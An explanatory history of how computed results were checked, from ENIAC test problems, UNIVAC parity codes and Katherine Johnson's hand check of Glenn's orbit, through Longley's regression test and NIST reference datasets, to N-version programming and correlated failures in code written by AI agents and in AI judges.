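People could still work out a small part of a problem by hand and compare their answers with the machine's. Six women from the army's computing staff became the ENIAC's first programmers, and one of them, Jean Jennings, described their methods in Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC*. Two of the six, Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman, calculated a test trajectory by hand, using exactly the steps the ENIAC would follow. If the machine's figures didn't match, the programmers could find the step where they first differed. But because the hand calculation followed the machine's method, a mistake in the method would appear in both.

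Jennings and Betty Snyder checked the trajectory program repeatedly and were convinced it was perfect. The night before the ENIAC's public demonstration in February 1946, the calculated shell reached the ground and kept going. They searched for the cause until about two in the morning. Snyder worked it out overnight and fixed the error by changing one switch. The error was easy to notice because real shells stop at the ground, but a slightly wrong figure for air resistance would have given a believable trajectory.

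By 1949 BRL required a hand-computed sample for every problem. *Preparation of Problems for the BRL Calculating Machines* (Harrison, Holberton and Lotkin, 1949) advised that using each formula once, with representative numbers, should be enough to check the coding. In its worked example, the machine would produce about 5,000 values of an integral, and the hand calculation covered three.

All three came from the start of a run, where the integral is no more than about 0.04, but elsewhere in the table it can reach 147. A programmer who had left too little room for large numbers would therefore have found no error in the sample. To check the sizes of the numbers as well, Harrison and colleagues recommended working out a whole run by hand, about a hundred values.

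These samples checked the program and how the operators had set it up. Operators had to look for faulty parts separately, because the ENIAC had no built-in check on its arithmetic. According to the U.S. Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*, written in 1948, the machine had about 20,000 tubes and ran for only a few hours on average before something failed. Some worn tubes gave a wrong result only once in a hundred to a thousand operations. *ENIAC simulation* reports tube failures only two or three times a week. The figures may refer to different periods, and the Army's figure also covers failures in the power supply, switches and plugs.

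The army checked the ENIAC by running test problems with known answers. To test the multiplier, operators fed in about 120 cards, each with two numbers and their product. The ENIAC multiplied each pair 100 times, added the results, moved the decimal point to divide by 100, and printed any difference from the product on the card. The repetition made a worn tube more likely to fail during the test, which took about a minute.

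Testing every unit took about half an hour, and four people needed roughly another half hour to change 3,600 switches for the test and change them back. They could make new mistakes while restoring the original problem, so the procedure included comparing the instructions on the switches with a copy on cards. A shorter test could stay on the machine during a job, and operators could run it every few hours. If it failed, everything computed since the last successful test was suspect. If a tube failed during the job but worked normally during the next test, the failure would go unnoticed.

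In their 1945 report, Eckert and Mauchly dismissed running the same problem twice as "probably of no value at all". They expected most tube failures to be permanent, so a second run would repeat the error. The army's experience suggests they underestimated repeat runs. A tube that fails once in a thousand operations is unlikely to spoil the same step twice, so comparing two runs would usually expose the error. But a second run would not reveal a permanent fault, as they argued, and it would not reveal a mistake in the program either.

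### Checks inside the machines

Bell Laboratories built its calculators from telephone relays, which are electrical switches with moving contacts. Relays usually failed because dust got between the contacts, and the dust often shook loose after a few operations. Test problems run before and after a job could easily miss such a fault, so the machine needed to check every step.

The designers used a self-checking number code. The machine represented each decimal digit with seven relays, in a group of two and a group of five. A digit was valid only if exactly one relay in each group operated. If dust stopped one of those relays, its group had none operating, and the machine halted before the next step. Four relays would have been enough to represent a digit, so the check required three extra. The check could miss a double fault, in which one relay failed and another in the same group operated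 by mistake.

In their report, Eckert and Mauchly rated step-by-step checking of relays among the best built-in checks, partly because it showed engineers where the fault was. BRL bought two complete Bell systems, which could run unattended for long periods, according to Harrison and colleagues. The code allowed the laboratory to run a different problem on each machine instead of using them to check each other. But the machines took about a second for a multiplication that took the ENIAC about 12 milliseconds.

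Tubes were faster, and Eckert and Mauchly preferred to check them by duplication. For the ENIAC's successor, the EDVAC, they planned two copies of the arithmetic and control circuits. They expected memory to make up most of the machine, so the second copies would add relatively little to its size. They also planned two copies of the circuit that compared the answers, in case one failed.

Eckert and Mauchly's company finished BINAC, a smaller computer than their ENIAC, in 1949. It had two complete processors, each with its own memory, which ran the same program in step and compared results. A fault in either one would normally make their results differ, so the machine could stop before giving a wrong answer. The second processor and memory added no computing capacity, and doubling the parts roughly doubled the chance of a breakdown.

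UNIVAC I, which the company delivered to the US Census Bureau in 1951, used less duplication. As Eckert, Weiner and colleagues (1951) explain in *The UNIVAC system*, it had two copies of the main arithmetic circuits and of some control circuits, but only one memory. An odd-even code protected the memory. Six pulse positions represented each character, and the machine added a pulse in a seventh position whenever the number of pulses was even, so every correct character had an odd number. One missing or extra pulse made the number even, and the computer stopped, but two such errors in the same character could cancel out.

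The code made each character about 17 per cent longer, whereas a second memory would have doubled the equipment. The computer also interrupted its work every five seconds to test the whole memory, which took about 1 per cent of its time. When it read a block of magnetic tape, it counted the characters and stopped if there were not exactly 720.

During UNIVAC's first eight months, engineers found a fault that sometimes erased numbers when the computer read them from memory. It lasted seconds or minutes at a time, and they eventually traced it to an unwanted oscillation in one tube. An erased character presumably had no pulses, so the odd-even check could catch it, because zero is even. Another fault came from the design. If the computer multiplied while reading a tape backwards, the two operations overloaded a timing signal and the tape ran off its reel. Duplication is a poor defence against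 design faults because both copies have the same weakness.

UNIVAC's designers wrote that the faith one could put in an unchecked computer of its size was "exceedingly low". They were selling the machine, so they had a reason to praise its checks, but their repair record supports the claim. Even after the rate of tube failures had settled, about two tubes a week failed and stopped a computation.

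The designers also wrote that the built-in checks made mathematical checks on their matrix calculations "completely unnecessary", apart from one overall check. That claim seems too strong, because the mathematical checks they did run could catch errors that duplicate circuits would miss. They calculated one matrix product in two different orders and compared the answers. Inverting a 50-row matrix took 75 minutes, and they spent another 45 minutes measuring the errors in the result. They also put the solutions to a system of 385 equations back into the equations to see how well they fitted.

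Substituting a solution into its equations is a programmed check, a test written into a computation so that the machine checks its own results. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to plan the EDVAC, led a group that built another computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. That computer relied mainly on programmed checks instead of duplicate circuits, which saved equipment but took running time and programming effort.

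A good programmed check can take far less arithmetic than repeating the calculation. Solving 100 general equations in 100 unknowns by standard elimination takes about 100³/3, or 333,000, multiplications. Substituting the answer back into the equations takes only 100², or 10,000. This check can catch mistakes in the solving program as well as hardware faults, but not errors in copying the equations. It can also miss an inaccurate answer, because in some systems such answers still fit the equations closely.

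### Wilkes and the errors in programs

Two copies of a circuit given the same wrong instruction will normally produce the same wrong answer, so the comparing circuit detects no difference. Self-checking codes don't catch the error either, because the wrong number is in a valid form. Prony's office had the same problem when both sections received the same wrong starting value.

Maurice Wilkes came across the problem at Cambridge in 1949, soon after his group's computer, the EDSAC, began working. He wrote a program to solve the Airy equation, y″ = xy, which is used in the theory of rainbows. His uncorrected version survives on paper tape. Campbell-Kelly (1992), in *The Airy tape*, describes the program as probably the first substantial application written for a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999) cites the science writer Ivars Peterson's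 view that the program's mistakes could almost supply a course in debugging, or finding and correcting program errors.

In his memoir, which *The Discovery of Debugging* quotes, Wilkes recalled walking between the EDSAC and the punching equipment in June 1949 when he realised that he would spend "a good part of the remainder of my life" finding errors in his own programs. He also told the story in a 1979 lecture. Both accounts come from at least thirty years after the event, so the exact moment may be less reliable than the general point. The tape is better evidence because it preserves the mistakes.

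Campbell-Kelly argues that the first programmers had not expected debugging to be a problem, and that the experience led the Cambridge group to develop more systematic methods and debugging aids. Their surprise is understandable, since a human computer could question an impossible instruction, while the EDSAC carried out whatever was on the tape.

If a programmer had put a minus sign in the Airy equation, y″ = xy, the machine would have solved y″ = −xy, and duplicate circuits, a second run and differencing would all have missed the error. A hand calculation from the original equation could have exposed it, as could J. C. P. Miller's table of solutions, published in 1946.

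Program errors soon wasted enough time to be worth recording. Lyons, a British catering company, built a computer called LEO for its office work. Its archive includes a list of program errors from October 1952 to January 1953 and an analysis of the working time lost to them, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Programming Errors*.

Electronic computers also made some errors harder for outsiders to find. De Mol and Durand-Richard (2016) argue in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* that the making and use of tables gradually moved inside the machine. BRL's Bell computers, for example, had tables of sines and logarithms permanently wired in. Readers could not correct these tables the way they had corrected printed ones, because a machine often used a value in the next step without printing it.

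### Why duplicated arithmetic became rare

The case for duplicating circuits was strongest when they failed often. Suppose hardware faults spoil 1 run in 10 and program errors spoil 1 run in 20. Duplication could then prevent about two thirds of wrong results. If better components reduce hardware faults to 1 run in 10,000 and program errors stay the same, duplication prevents only about 0.2 per cent of wrong results, but the second set of circuits still has to be built, powered and repaired.

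Transistors and then integrated circuits brought that kind of improvement, and most manufacturers stopped duplicating the arithmetic in ordinary computers. This was probably the right choice for most users, who could spend the money saved on a faster machine or on testing programs. Codes such as the odd-even check remained useful for memory and for moving data because they needed little extra equipment.

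However, the argument depends on people using some of the savings to check programs, and a customer could just as easily use them all to produce more output. A computer without duplicate arithmetic could also make an occasional hardware error without stopping. The change was gradual. In a survey of American computers, BRL (1961) recorded that the UNIVAC LARC, a large scientific computer, still checked all its arithmetic and data transfers automatically.

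Duplication survived where a wrong answer or a breakdown could do serious harm, including in aircraft, spacecraft and communications networks. Some of these systems use three copies, because a disagreement between two shows that something has failed but often not which copy is right. With three, the system can use the majority result and continue. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1 in 100, this is about 1 in 3,400. Majority voting does not protect against a mistake in a program that all three copies run.

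### What happened to the army's human computers

By 1945 the army's computing unit in Philadelphia had about 80 women and three men, in eight sections. That spring the army asked each supervisor to name one person they could spare to work on the ENIAC. Supervisors could not name themselves, because the army did not want to interrupt work on the firing tables. This excluded the most experienced people from the first programming jobs. Jennings, who got one of those jobs, had joined only a few months earlier and was the second reserve.

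Some of them made long careers in programming. Snyder, later Betty Holberton, went to work for Eckert and Mauchly in 1947. She wrote much of the software for the first UNIVAC and helped standardise the programming language Fortran. She retired in 1983.

Lila Todd, one of the supervisors, had to wait until 1951 to join the ENIAC. She recalled that the army led the supervisors to believe they would move to the machine after the war. Instead it transferred the computing unit to Aberdeen in November 1945, where Todd took charge of 15 mathematicians. She left to have a child in 1947 and joined the ENIAC when she returned. She later programmed several of its successors and stayed at the laboratory until 1979. Another supervisor, Ruth Rauschenberger, never became a programmer. She worked on bombing tables at Aberdeen until 1950, when she left to raise a family.

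Todd said she was one of the few who chose to go to Aberdeen, so most of her colleagues' jobs with the army apparently ended with the move. The war was over, and the ENIAC was not the immediate cause, since it was still being tested in Philadelphia and did not move to Aberdeen until early 1947. Fritz collected accounts from ten of the women, mostly those who had worked on the ENIAC, and much less is known about the people who left in 1945.

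UNIVAC's designers expected a small group of highly trained operators to replace the large staff of a punched-card office. Those operators would need to recognise a malfunction early and decide whether to stop the machine.

BRL still had work for human computers in 1949. Harrison and colleagues thought their own example, which had 5,000 values, was worth putting on a machine only if there were too few people to finish it in time. They recommended doing a job by hand if it needed a few hours of calculation and little repetition.

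## People check the computer: John Glenn's orbit and Longley's regressions

NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia used both human and electronic computers in the 1960s. Katherine Johnson, a mathematician who had joined Langley as a human computer, recalculated the astronaut John Glenn's planned orbit before his flight in February 1962 because he did not want to rely on the machines alone. Five years later, the statistician James Longley worked a regression by desk calculator and found that most of the computer programs he tested could not produce the correct answer without help. Both problems were still small enough for one person to do by hand.

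### Johnson's calculation

Before John Glenn became the first American to orbit the earth, IBM computers in Washington, Cape Canaveral and Bermuda were programmed with the equations for his capsule's path from liftoff to splashdown. Shetterly writes in *Katherine Johnson Biography* that the astronauts distrusted these machines, which were prone to "hiccups and blackouts". Glenn asked the engineers to have Katherine Johnson run the same numbers through the same equations on her mechanical desktop calculator.

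According to NASA, which gives the most exact account of the check, Johnson took a day and a half to calculate 11 variables to eight significant digits, and her results matched the computer's exactly. Eight digits can give a distance of 6,500 kilometres to the nearest 10 centimetres. This is a measure of how closely the two calculations agreed, since nobody could have predicted the capsule's position that precisely.

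Her check could reveal a fault in the machine or a mistake in the program, such as a mistyped constant, but not an error in the equations, because she used the same ones. The hand-computed trajectory used to test the ENIAC in 1946 had the same limitation.

Johnson knew this kind of equation unusually well. In *Determination of Azimuth Angle at Burnout for Placing a Satellite*, Skopinski and Johnson (1960) related a satellite's position in its orbit to the latitude and longitude beneath it on the turning earth. They also showed how to find the direction a rocket must be heading when its engine cuts out for the satellite to pass over a chosen place. Both of their worked examples cover a little more than three orbits, close to the length of Glenn's flight, and account for the earth not being a perfect sphere.

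It is unclear how much of the computers' program came from that report. If a lot of it did, Johnson was checking a program based on her own work. She would then have been very good at spotting programming mistakes, but less likely than an outsider to question the equations.

NASA writes that the match gave Glenn and everyone else confidence that the critical software was reliable. That confidence was reasonable, but one worked case can't prove reliability. The computers would have to process new tracking data during the flight, and a machine that worked when Johnson checked it could still break down on the day.

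### When she did it

In the 2016 film *Hidden Figures*, Glenn waits at the launch pad while Johnson does the calculation in about 25 seconds and runs to Mission Control with the answer. NASA says the check took place well before the launch. collectSPACE's *'Hidden Figures'* (2017) points out that Johnson was in Virginia and Mission Control was in Florida.

The date of the request is uncertain. Margot Lee Shetterly, who wrote the book behind the film, went through many boxes of reports and computer printouts from the Mercury programme without finding a document that dates it. Her book places the request in the three days before the launch. Johnson told her it was "weeks before", but she was recalling it more than fifty years later and gave different timings in different interviews. The film's director said the work took three days, while Shetterly and NASA say it took a day and a half.

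The date of Johnson's check matters because it affects how much the flight depended on it. On January 27 Glenn lay in the capsule for nearly six hours until clouds forced a postponement. If Johnson did the calculation in February, Glenn had already been prepared to fly without it. collectSPACE suggests that Johnson may have done the work earlier than she remembered, or that the delays may have given Glenn time to think of asking for it.

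Glenn's words come from Johnson's memory and vary a little between tellings. Shetterly told Michigan Public (2016) that Glenn wanted the check as part of his pre-flight checklist, which makes the request sound more like a formal step than a sudden doubt. In every version, he asked for Johnson and she confirmed the computer's figures.

### What became of Langley's computing pools

Langley hired its first five human computers in 1935 to take over calculations that engineers had been doing. By 1946 the laboratory had trained about 400 women for the work. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the computers' routine. They read pressures from photographs taken during wind-tunnel tests, did the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results. The figures and graphs had to pass an accuracy check before going back to the engineers.

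*What it took to be a NASA computer* (Physics Today, 2017) quotes an internal memo reporting that the engineers admitted the women did the work "more rapidly and accurately than they could". So at Langley, much of the skill in calculating had moved from the engineers to the women in the computing pools before any electronic computer arrived.

Electronic computers made human computing obsolete as a profession, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) states, but the change took decades. McLennan and Gainer found human computers at Langley into the 1970s, and many of them had taken up programming by then. When the laboratory acquired a Bell computer in 1947, a computing group under Sara Bullock programmed it.

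The laboratory had put its Black computers in a segregated pool, West Computing, which Dorothy Vaughan led for nearly a decade. The pool closed in 1958, when Langley became part of the new NASA. Shetterly recounts that Vaughan and many of her staff joined an integrated division that worked with electronic computers, and that Vaughan became an expert in Fortran. People with that background could read a program and also do its calculation by hand.

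Christine Darden, a later recruit, had already studied programming at college when Langley hired her as a computer in 1967. After five years without promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms and eventually became an engineer. The move helped her career but took a trained checker away from computing.

Johnson had left the pool within weeks of arriving in 1953 and worked with engineers from then on. In 1967 she and two colleagues published a method for guiding a spacecraft manually if the automatic guidance failed between the earth and the moon. The navigator would work out the spacecraft's position from the stars, then predict its path using grids of numbers that the report supplied for different distances from the moon. Those numbers had to be prepared in advance because a crew could hardly have derived them during an emergency.

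### Longley's test

Longley's test concerned regression, a method for estimating how much each of several explanatory variables contributes to a result. The usual version, least squares, chooses the coefficients (the weights on the variables) that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Economists were running regressions on electronic computers by the 1960s, and few would have repeated the arithmetic.

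In *An Appraisal of Least Squares Programs*, Longley (1967) used American figures from 1947 to 1962 to explain total employment with six variables: prices, national output, unemployment, the size of the armed forces, population and the year. He worked out the answer with a desk calculator and compared it with the answers from least-squares programs then in use.

Longley could get accurate results from most of the programs only by changing either the data or the program to suit the other. He traced the problem to methods that suited desk calculators but not computers that kept about eight digits. A person at a desk calculator could see when a calculation needed more digits and keep them. The programs rounded to the digits available and printed an answer, and the user had no way to tell whether it was accurate. The built-in checks of early computers would not have caught these errors, because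 the circuits were working as designed.

Longley's desk calculation has held up well. NIST, the US standards agency, later recalculated the problem to very high precision, and its coefficient on prices matches Longley's. The NIST value, as reproduced by the statistical software company Stata, is 15.0618722713733.

### How rounding can change a sign

A much smaller problem shows how this happens. Suppose a statistician has three observations of two explanatory variables, A and B, and a result, Y:

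| | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Third | 12 | 13 | 25 |

Y is always A plus B, so the correct coefficients, a and b, are both 1. The standard method multiplies the columns together, adds up the products and solves the resulting equations for a and b. The 365 below, for example, is 10² + 11² + 12².

Now suppose the computer keeps only two digits. It can store all the data exactly, but it has to round the sums:

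| | Exact sums | Sums rounded to two digits |
|---|---|---|
| First equation | 365a + 377b = 742 | 370a + 380b = 740 |
| Second equation | 377a + 390b = 767 | 380a + 390b = 770 |
| Solution | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 40, b = −37 |

No sum has changed by more than 1.4 per cent, yet one coefficient is 40 times too large and the other has the wrong sign. This happens even if the computer makes no further rounding errors while solving the equations.

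This happens because A and B are nearly the same. The first two observations show only that a and b add up to 2, so only the third can separate them, and rounding swamps the small difference it contains. If B were less like A, the same rounding would have little effect.

Putting the wrong answer back into the data would expose it here, because it gives 40 × 12 − 37 × 13 = −1 for the third result, which should be 25. But the check is less reliable than this suggests, because coefficients of −1 and 3 also include a wrong sign and still fit quite closely, giving 20, 22 and 27.

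Longley's variables overlap in the same way. National output, population and prices all grew fairly steadily after the war, so each gives nearly the same information as the year. The correlation between national output and the year is about 0.995, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly.

The sums are also much too long for an eight-digit machine. National output in 1962 was 554,894 million dollars, and its square, 307,907,351,236, has twelve digits, so the machine loses the last four. The squares of the 16 years add up to 61,121,464. If every year were replaced by the average, 1954.5, the total would be 61,121,124. The difference of 340 is the only part of the sum that reflects how the years vary, and a rounding error of a few hundred would wipe it out.

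Changing the data can avoid much of this. If the statistician numbers the years from 1 to 16, their squares add up to only 1,496, and the regression is otherwise the same. In the small example, replacing B with the difference between B and A gives coefficients of about 0.3 and 1.6 with the same two-digit sums. These are still poor, but both have the right sign.

Better arithmetic would not have made all of Longley's coefficients meaningful. NIST's standard deviation for the coefficient on prices, which measures its statistical uncertainty, is about 85, more than five times the coefficient itself, so the data cannot show whether higher prices went with more employment or less. Longley's problem is still a fair test of the programs, because they were all given the same 16 rows of data and should have produced the same numbers.

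### Reference values replace the desk calculator

Longley had to do the regression himself to find out that the programs were wrong. Later users can avoid that work by testing a program against a reference value, which is an answer established separately to high accuracy. In the 1990s, after companies raised concerns about the accuracy of statistical software, NIST began publishing datasets with certified answers for testing programs this way.

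Longley's data are among NIST's linear regression test problems. NIST calculated the answers with 500 digits and rounded them to 15, so the check on a computer program was now another program that kept far more digits. NIST is rightly cautious in calling its answers "best-available" solutions.

Other datasets are artificial. In the early 1970s Roy Wampler, a statistician at the same agency under its old name, made up problems whose answers he chose beforehand. One adds the first five powers of x to 1, for every whole number x from 0 to 20, so all six coefficients are exactly 1. The reference values need no calculation, but the problem is still hard for a computer. At x = 20 the fifth power is 3,200,000, and the standard method squares it, which gives a 14-digit number.

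Programmers had better methods long before NIST released the collection. NIST's *Linear Regression* says that problems persisted even though reliable code was available, often because developers had not chosen the best method or had not programmed it well.

### How the packages scored

Testers usually measure accuracy by the log relative error, or LRE. If e is a program's answer and c is the certified one, then

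LRE = −log₁₀(|e − c| / |c|).

The result is roughly the number of correct digits. A program that gives 15.06 for Longley's coefficient on prices scores about 3.9, and one that gives −15.06 scores below zero. Stata caps the score at 15 when it publishes its own results.

Before NIST's datasets existed, two groups of statisticians ran a set of tests on nine data-analysis systems and found problems in all of them, including Excel and SAS, according to the US Geological Survey. Some packages also performed differently on different types of computer. Günther Sawitzki, who reported the results in 1994, warned that "the absence of error reports does not imply a recommendation".

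Bruce McCullough, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, turned NIST's datasets into part of a wider test. It also covered random numbers and the probability values that statisticians once looked up in tables. McCullough (1999), in *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software*, applied it to three leading packages and found these weaknesses:

| Task | Packages with weaknesses |
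|---|---|
| Generating random numbers | SAS, SPSS, S-Plus |
| Calculating correlations | S-Plus |
| Comparing the averages of several groups | SAS, SPSS |
| Fitting curves by nonlinear least squares | SAS, SPSS |

Linear regression, which the programs of 1967 handled badly, is not on the list. The big packages had apparently dealt with Longley's problem by then, but they still had trouble with some simpler calculations. Comparing group averages needs only sums and squares, but a program can lose digits there for much the same reason as in regression.

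### How the vendors replied

In 1999, McCullough reviewed SHAZAM, a software package for economists, along with three competitors. In response, SHAZAM's developers adopted a better method for calculating variance, added a new random number generator that passed all the tests he had used, and made the probability values more accurate.

One dataset used to demonstrate the improvement in SHAZAM has 1,001 numbers with an average of 10,000,000.2 and a variance of 0.01. A common shortcut for the variance is to average the squares and subtract the square of the average. Here both quantities are about 100 trillion, so a difference of 0.01 appears only in the 17th digit, but a standard computer number holds about 16. The revised program gave 0.01. On another dataset, it gave a standard deviation of 0.0790105478190507, compared with a certified value of 0.0790105478190518, which is an LRE of nearly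 14.

SAS ran the NIST tests on two releases of its own software and published the results, as Stata did. Wolfram's *Mathematica Achieves Unparalleled Accuracy as a Statistical Package* advertised the software with results from McCullough, an outside tester, and quoted his finding that Mathematica was "markedly superior" to SAS, SPSS, S-Plus and Excel.

Companies that test their own products have an interest in the results. Certified values make this less of a problem, because anyone with a copy of the program can run the same data and compare the digits. But developers know the datasets in advance. A company could improve its score on NIST's datasets without making its program better on other data, much as Buckingham's human computer had adjusted a table so that its differences looked regular.

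### Where current software stands

Developers still test software with Longley's 16 rows of data. The 2026 release of gretl, a free statistics program, includes NIST's *Longley.dat* among its test files. The software group KDE includes Longley's and Wampler's problems in the tests for its data-analysis program, LabPlot. Including these tests doesn't guarantee that a program will score well on them, but developers can rerun them after every change and see at once whether they have broken an answer that used to be right.

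Testing software against reference datasets is much cheaper than employing people who can do regressions by desk calculator, and it covers far more programs than Longley could have tested. But it works only on problems that somebody has already solved. NIST warns that a package can give correct results for every dataset in the collection and still give wrong ones for a user's own data. Each reference dataset tests only one input, while a formal proof that a program is correct could cover all of them.

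The library of programs that Lozier planned for the successor to the 1964 handbook would ease this limitation for mathematical functions, because it could compute a reference value wherever a user needed one, not only at the printed points. Regression has no such list of inputs, because every user brings different data.

Users can still run a simple check without knowing the right answer. Subtracting 1946 from every year in Longley's data should change the intercept, the constant term in the equation, but not the other six coefficients. If those coefficients change noticeably, the program is losing digits.

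## Programs and AI models made separately that fail on the same inputs

N-version programming applies double computation to software. N teams separately write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Unlike duplicate circuits running a single program, separately written programs may contain different mistakes. How much the vote helps depends on whether the versions fail independently.

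By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on pairs of programs in systems where a failure could be dangerous. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) describe two cases in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed.

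Some supporters of the method also argued that two versions could check each other during testing, so nobody would have to work out the right answers. Others thought that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this assumed that two separately written programs would seldom fail on the same input.

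### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight was at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a program for the same anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

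Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 results differed from the 28th program's or if the version crashed. They estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of use.

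The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs.

However, the versions often failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
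| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, they would have been expected to do so on about 126 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

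The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain them. One Virginia version and one Irvine version failed together on 325 inputs, when about 2 would be expected if they failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or, when the other two points are on the same side, 0 degrees. At least two programmers checked for only one of these angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

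Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they did not think the specification had caused the common faults. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

### Avizienis's objections

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, argued with his former students that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and not the method as UCLA practised it. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, the testing was inadequate and there were no documented rules for keeping the programmers apart. The problem was also small. Its specification was six pages long, and one student had programmed it in 327 lines. In their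 own project, with six versions and a 64-page specification, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered each of these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. Their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Some of their programmers had been 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. The UCLA specification was long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room for different designs.

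The reply also explains why counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and then a vote may fail too. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested for independence.

The best evidence against Avizienis's position comes from a later NASA study. Four universities produced 20 versions by a method closely related to UCLA's, and tests on 921,000 inputs again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, since all these experiments used students. Knight and Leveson could cite one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, whose failures correlated with those of a student with none. This is only one case, but there was no evidence that professionals would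 have done better.

### Why independent programmers produce dependent failures

David Eckhardt, of NASA's Langley laboratory, and L. D. Lee had explained in 1985 that programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. A version's average failure rate is the average of θ over all the inputs it will meet. If two people write their versions separately, the chance that both fail on a particular input x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Their chance of failing together in general is therefore the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

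P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on the same input would be the product of their individual failure rates. This holds only if every input is equally hard, and any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

Suppose 2 per cent of inputs are hard and each causes half of all versions to fail, while the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. If versions failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.01 per cent of inputs. But on each hard input the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four, so they fail together on 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent of all inputs, which is 50 times as often.

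Averaged over all possible pairs, two of Knight and Leveson's versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 in a million, so the second term, the variance, accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the analysis to versions made by different methods. If an input has difficulty θ for one method and φ for the other, the chance that both versions fail is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of θ and φ. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions can fail together less often than independence predicts. Lardner and the table maker Miller had recommended using different methods for much the same reason.

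### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies. Each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

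The agents did well individually, and 27 of the 48 versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different programming language often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of versions written in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

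Most of these failures had the same cause. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, while the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake can answer that they don't.

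Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. This overstates the benefit for a typical version, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, presumably those where a large cluster of versions failed together, so a vote could not correct them.

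Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which used twelve models, five languages and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and that share was below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the wording of the instructions.

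### AI models that judge other models

AI developers also use models to check other models' answers, including code, because people are slower and more expensive. A model used this way, called a judge, often has no answer key, so it can miss a mistake that it would have made itself.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

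| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

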